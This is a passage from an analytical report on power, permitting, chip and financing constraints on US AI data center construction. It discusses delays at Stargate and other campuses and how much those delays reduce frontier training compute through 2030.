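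The fuel cells still need gas. In March, the state land office refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May FERC opened a full review of the route. The pipeline could no longer start service by August 15, 2026, as its contract had called for. Epoch AI's November chart still shows the whole campus complete in 2028, so the delay could be shorter than SemiAnalysis estimates.

The New Mexico campus depends entirely on its own generation, so the grid was not the immediate cause of its delay. Colossus 2 avoided a delay by running on its own turbines for more than a year before it connected to the large TVA link.

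Other late sites had different problems.

| Site | Promised date | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, New Mexico | First half of 2027 | First power expected in 2029 | Permits and pipeline for on-site power |
| Stargate, Shackelford County, Texas (1.4 GW) | Second half of 2026 | One of six cleared plots showed development in April 2026 | Unclear |
| Nebius, New Jersey (first 50 MW) | September 2025 | Finished in January or February 2026 | Late equipment and slow installation of cooling |
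| Core Scientific, Denton, Texas (250 MW) | End of 2025 | Missed | Permits, redesign for new Nvidia servers, weather |

Latitude Media reports that the Shackelford County site's developers plan to run it entirely on up to 1.4 GW of gas generators, so it is probably not waiting for the grid. The account of its progress comes from satellite images that Tom's Hardware described. The Nebius and Core Scientific sites are much smaller than a frontier campus, but they show how often ordinary construction problems cause delays. Nebius later also had trouble getting a permit for its gas plant, so one site can be late for several reasons.

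Stargate as a whole is still growing. In April 2026, Epoch AI counted 0.3 GW in operation at Abilene, with six other US sites under construction, and projected more than 9 GW by 2029. By November, Abilene alone had more than 0.8 GW of IT power.

Some delays are too short to matter. In August, Georgia Power postponed the start of its 25-year contract with OpenAI by 12 days after state regulators signaled that they would object to the terms (Skibell, 2026, *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*). The campus is not due to receive its first power until 2028.

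### Is half of the 2026 capacity late?

In April 2026, Bloomberg ran headlines saying that up to half of the American data centers planned for that year might be delayed or canceled, according to TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026). The figure came from the data firm Sightline Climate, which expected about 12 GW to open in 2026 but found only about 5 GW under construction. SynMax, which tracks building sites by satellite, found signs of possible delay at 40 percent of the AI data centers it examined. The companies denied that their projects were late.

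Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that Sightline counted speculative projects that had no realistic chance of opening in 2026. One developer announced a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images show no physical progress. They also say Sightline missed much of the real construction, since the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by about 1 percent for the large cloud companies' own sites and by less than 5 percent for sites that others build and lease out.

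Both sides could be right. SemiAnalysis had already discounted developers' optimistic schedules, so the delays hardly changed its capacity forecast. That forecast is more useful than announced capacity for judging the effect on AI training, because a campus that was only ever announced could not have hosted a training run. Even if all of Sightline's missing 7 GW were real, it would be a third of the 21 GW that SemiAnalysis expects in 2026.

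These firms sell the data they use as evidence. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026), for instance, promotes the company's satellite data to investors. SemiAnalysis makes the more detailed argument, but it chose the examples itself.

Power is one of several causes of delay. Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that shortages of skilled labor and equipment, along with local opposition, threaten even projects backed by large technology companies. Some equipment shortages affect both the building and its power supply. Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of three to five years for bushings used in one part of a large transformer. The biggest buyers work around these shortages by ordering before construction starts and paying to hold a place in the manufacturer's queue, often with a deposit of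 10 to 15 percent for on-site power equipment.

Politics has become a larger risk since June, when SemiAnalysis published its reply. In it, Knuhtsen and colleagues dismissed moratoriums because they mostly covered places with few data centers, such as Maine, which had less than 5 MW planned. Texas then paused new connections in August. The pause could delay about 300 large data centers, although many projects are exempt (KERA News, 2026, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*). BloombergNEF estimated that it puts 20 percent of the national pipeline at risk of delay (Walton, 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*). In September the governor extended the pause to environmental permits (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*), which could also affect sites that generate their own power.

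The energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned capacity, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, faced new risk after the November elections (Wilden (2026), in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). As with the queues, much of that capacity would probably never have opened anyway.

### What a six-month delay costs

Training compute grows so fast that even short delays substantially shrink the largest run completed by a given date. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and every frontier run starts six months late, the largest run on any date is the one that should have finished six months earlier. The delay therefore divides the largest run's compute by 4.5^0.5, or about 2.1, a cut of a little more than half.

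That assumes the company trains the planned model on the same chips, only later. If only the power is late, the loss is smaller, because the company can fill the site with newer chips when it opens and still lengthen its runs at the usual rate. The delay then reduces the compute on a given date only by the missed growth in power, which has been about 2.2-fold a year.

| Delay | Compute left if the whole run is late | Compute left if only power is late |
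|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 69% | 82% |
| 6 months | 47% | 67% |
| 12 months | 22% | 45% |
| 24 months | 5% | 21% |

A developer that has already bought its chips will be closer to the middle column, and one that can still change its order will be closer to the right. In both cases the delay happens once, and compute then grows at its old rate, so the developer stays a fixed number of months behind schedule.

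Slower growth in power reduces compute more, because the loss increases every year. In EPRI's formula, compute grows 4.5-fold a year and power grows 2.2-fold, so chip efficiency and run length together account for the remaining factor of about 2.05. If power growth fell to 1.5-fold and the rest stayed the same, compute would grow about 3.1-fold a year (1.5 × 2.05).

If the largest training run grows 4.5-fold a year, it will be 410 times as large at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. If it grows 3.1-fold a year, it will be about 89 times as large, which is 4.6 times smaller than under the faster growth. Developers would then reach the 410-fold mark in the spring of 2032, about 16 months later than at the faster rate.

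The factor of 2.05 is near the top of the historical rates, and the midpoints of EPRI's ranges through 2030 give only 1.63. At 1.63, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year even if power kept its old pace, and 2.4-fold if power grew only 1.5-fold. Part of any slowdown before 2030 could therefore come from developers not wanting to train for longer, even if they had plenty of power.

### The largest site in mid-2028

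Construction plans suggest, as a rough test, that power at the largest site will grow more slowly than it has so far. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months. If that rate continued for 18 months from 1.04 GW of IT power in November 2026, the record would reach 1.04 × 2^1.8, or about 3.6 GW, in May 2028. Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site in Epoch AI's data, should reach about 2.26 GW that spring, 63 percent of the trend. On trend, a site that large would have opened around October 2027.

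Growth from 1.04 GW to 2.26 GW in 18 months is about 1.7-fold a year. Starting from the newer estimate of 1.25 GW for Colossus 2, it is only 1.5-fold a year, the same as in the slow case above.

The gap may still close. Epoch AI includes a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of being finished. Some developers go from empty land to a gigawatt of operating capacity in little more than a year, so a campus that opens in mid-2028 might not start construction until 2027. Companies can also add phases to existing sites. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis argued that SpaceX's plan for 10 GW in 2027 was realistic. If a quarter of that were on one campus, that campus would roughly match the trend for the end of 2027.

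Errors in the estimates probably don't explain the gap. Even if the true figure for Fairwater Wisconsin were 1.4 times higher, it would be only about 3.2 GW.

Power makes it harder to add capacity late. A site with 3.6 GW of IT power would need roughly 4.3 to 5 GW in total. Unless its developer has already arranged a connection, a new transmission line would be finished too late, and generators ordered in 2027 might also arrive too late.

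The gap doesn't necessarily limit the largest training run in 2028. EPRI expects that run to need 1 to 2 GW of facility power, and Microsoft could host it at Fairwater Wisconsin, which would have about 2.7 GW. If the largest site kept growing 1.5-fold a year, it would have about 5 GW at the start of 2030. That is near the low end of EPRI's range of 4 to 16 GW, while EPRI's median growth rate gives 9.5 GW. On that path, a power shortage at single sites would hold the largest run in 2030 to roughly half the size implied by the median rate, unless a company linked two campuses.

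### Why the largest run can keep growing

A developer that can't get enough new power can still give its largest training run a bigger share of the power it already has. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that AI companies split their power roughly equally between training, experiments and inference, so the largest run could grow a lot before it used all of a company's power.

Suppose a leading developer has 5.5 GW at the end of 2026, the middle of the outside forecasts for OpenAI and Anthropic. At EPRI's growth rates, its largest training run would use about 390 to 670 MW by that date, or 7 to 12 percent of its power. If the developer then got no new power and its largest run kept growing 2.2-fold a year, that run would need half of the developer's power by mid-2029. At 2.9-fold a year, it would need half by spring 2028.

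A company that used half its fleet (2.75 GW) for a 100-day run would give up about $7.5 to 9 billion in revenue if the run displaced paying customers, assuming each gigawatt earns $10 to 12 billion a year. If the run displaced experiments instead, the company would learn less about how to train the next model. Some of the fleet's older chips might also be unsuitable for the run.

A national shortage of power would affect inference and experiments before it affected the largest training runs. It would also hurt smaller developers, who have no large fleet of chips to draw on. In 2025, Anthropic expected a "substantial portion" of the 50 GW it forecast for American AI in 2028 to go to training several of the most capable models. If the country built only 35 GW, those runs could still go ahead, but their developers would have less computing capacity to serve users.

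### Chips, money and better methods

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4 would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's chips, chipmakers would have to produce about 100 million. By the end of 2025 they had sold about 20 million. If that total tripled every year, an illustrative rate from Epoch AI, it would pass 100 million in mid-2027. By this measure chips should not stop the trend before 2030 if memory and packaging plants keep up.

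SemiAnalysis expects chips to eventually become a tighter limit than power. In its scenario of all-out investment, companies overcome the gas turbine shortage and many other obstacles and eventually add hundreds of gigawatts of data centers a year, but adding chip production is still harder. A shortage of finished chips in 2026 and 2027 gives utilities and turbine makers time to catch up, but a jump in chip production could then make power scarce again.

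Money is a weaker limit for now. Epoch AI found in August 2026 that Anthropic's buildout suggests financing is unlikely to be the immediate constraint. But in June it had projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing their spending, and a fall in investor confidence could slow them quickly.

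At about $24 billion per gigawatt, a site at the bottom of EPRI's range for the largest sites in 2030 (4 GW) would cost about $96 billion, and one at the top (16 GW) would cost about $384 billion. The large cloud companies were investing nearly $700 billion in data centers in 2026, according to TechInsights. One company could plausibly pay for 4 GW, but 16 GW would take more than half of that total, so funding could limit a site of that size before power does.

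Better training methods can make up for some of the lost compute. Suppose that each year researchers find ways to train an equally capable model with a third of the compute. Effective compute would then grow 13.5-fold a year if physical compute grew 4.5-fold, and 9.3-fold if physical compute grew 3.1-fold. A power shortage would slow progress without stopping it, and companies would have more reason to look for efficient methods. But researchers need compute to test new methods, so a developer that protects its largest run by cutting experiments may lose some of this gain.

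### China as a test case

China has plenty of power but few advanced chips. Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology who toured the country's AI hubs in 2025, wrote that people there "treated energy availability as a given" (Fortune (2025)). If power were the main limit on AI everywhere, Chinese companies should have the largest sites.

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. At Colossus 2's current size, that would be about 100,000 H100-equivalents, as many as the first Colossus had in September 2024. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. Ample power can partly make up for inefficient chips, but not for a shortage of chips.

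The comparison shows that chips can be the limit where power is plentiful. It is weaker evidence about the United States, where companies can buy the best chips and the grid is short of capacity. It is also based on one site, and undiscovered sites could be larger. But it suggests that even with China's power supply, US companies would need many more chips to stay on trend.
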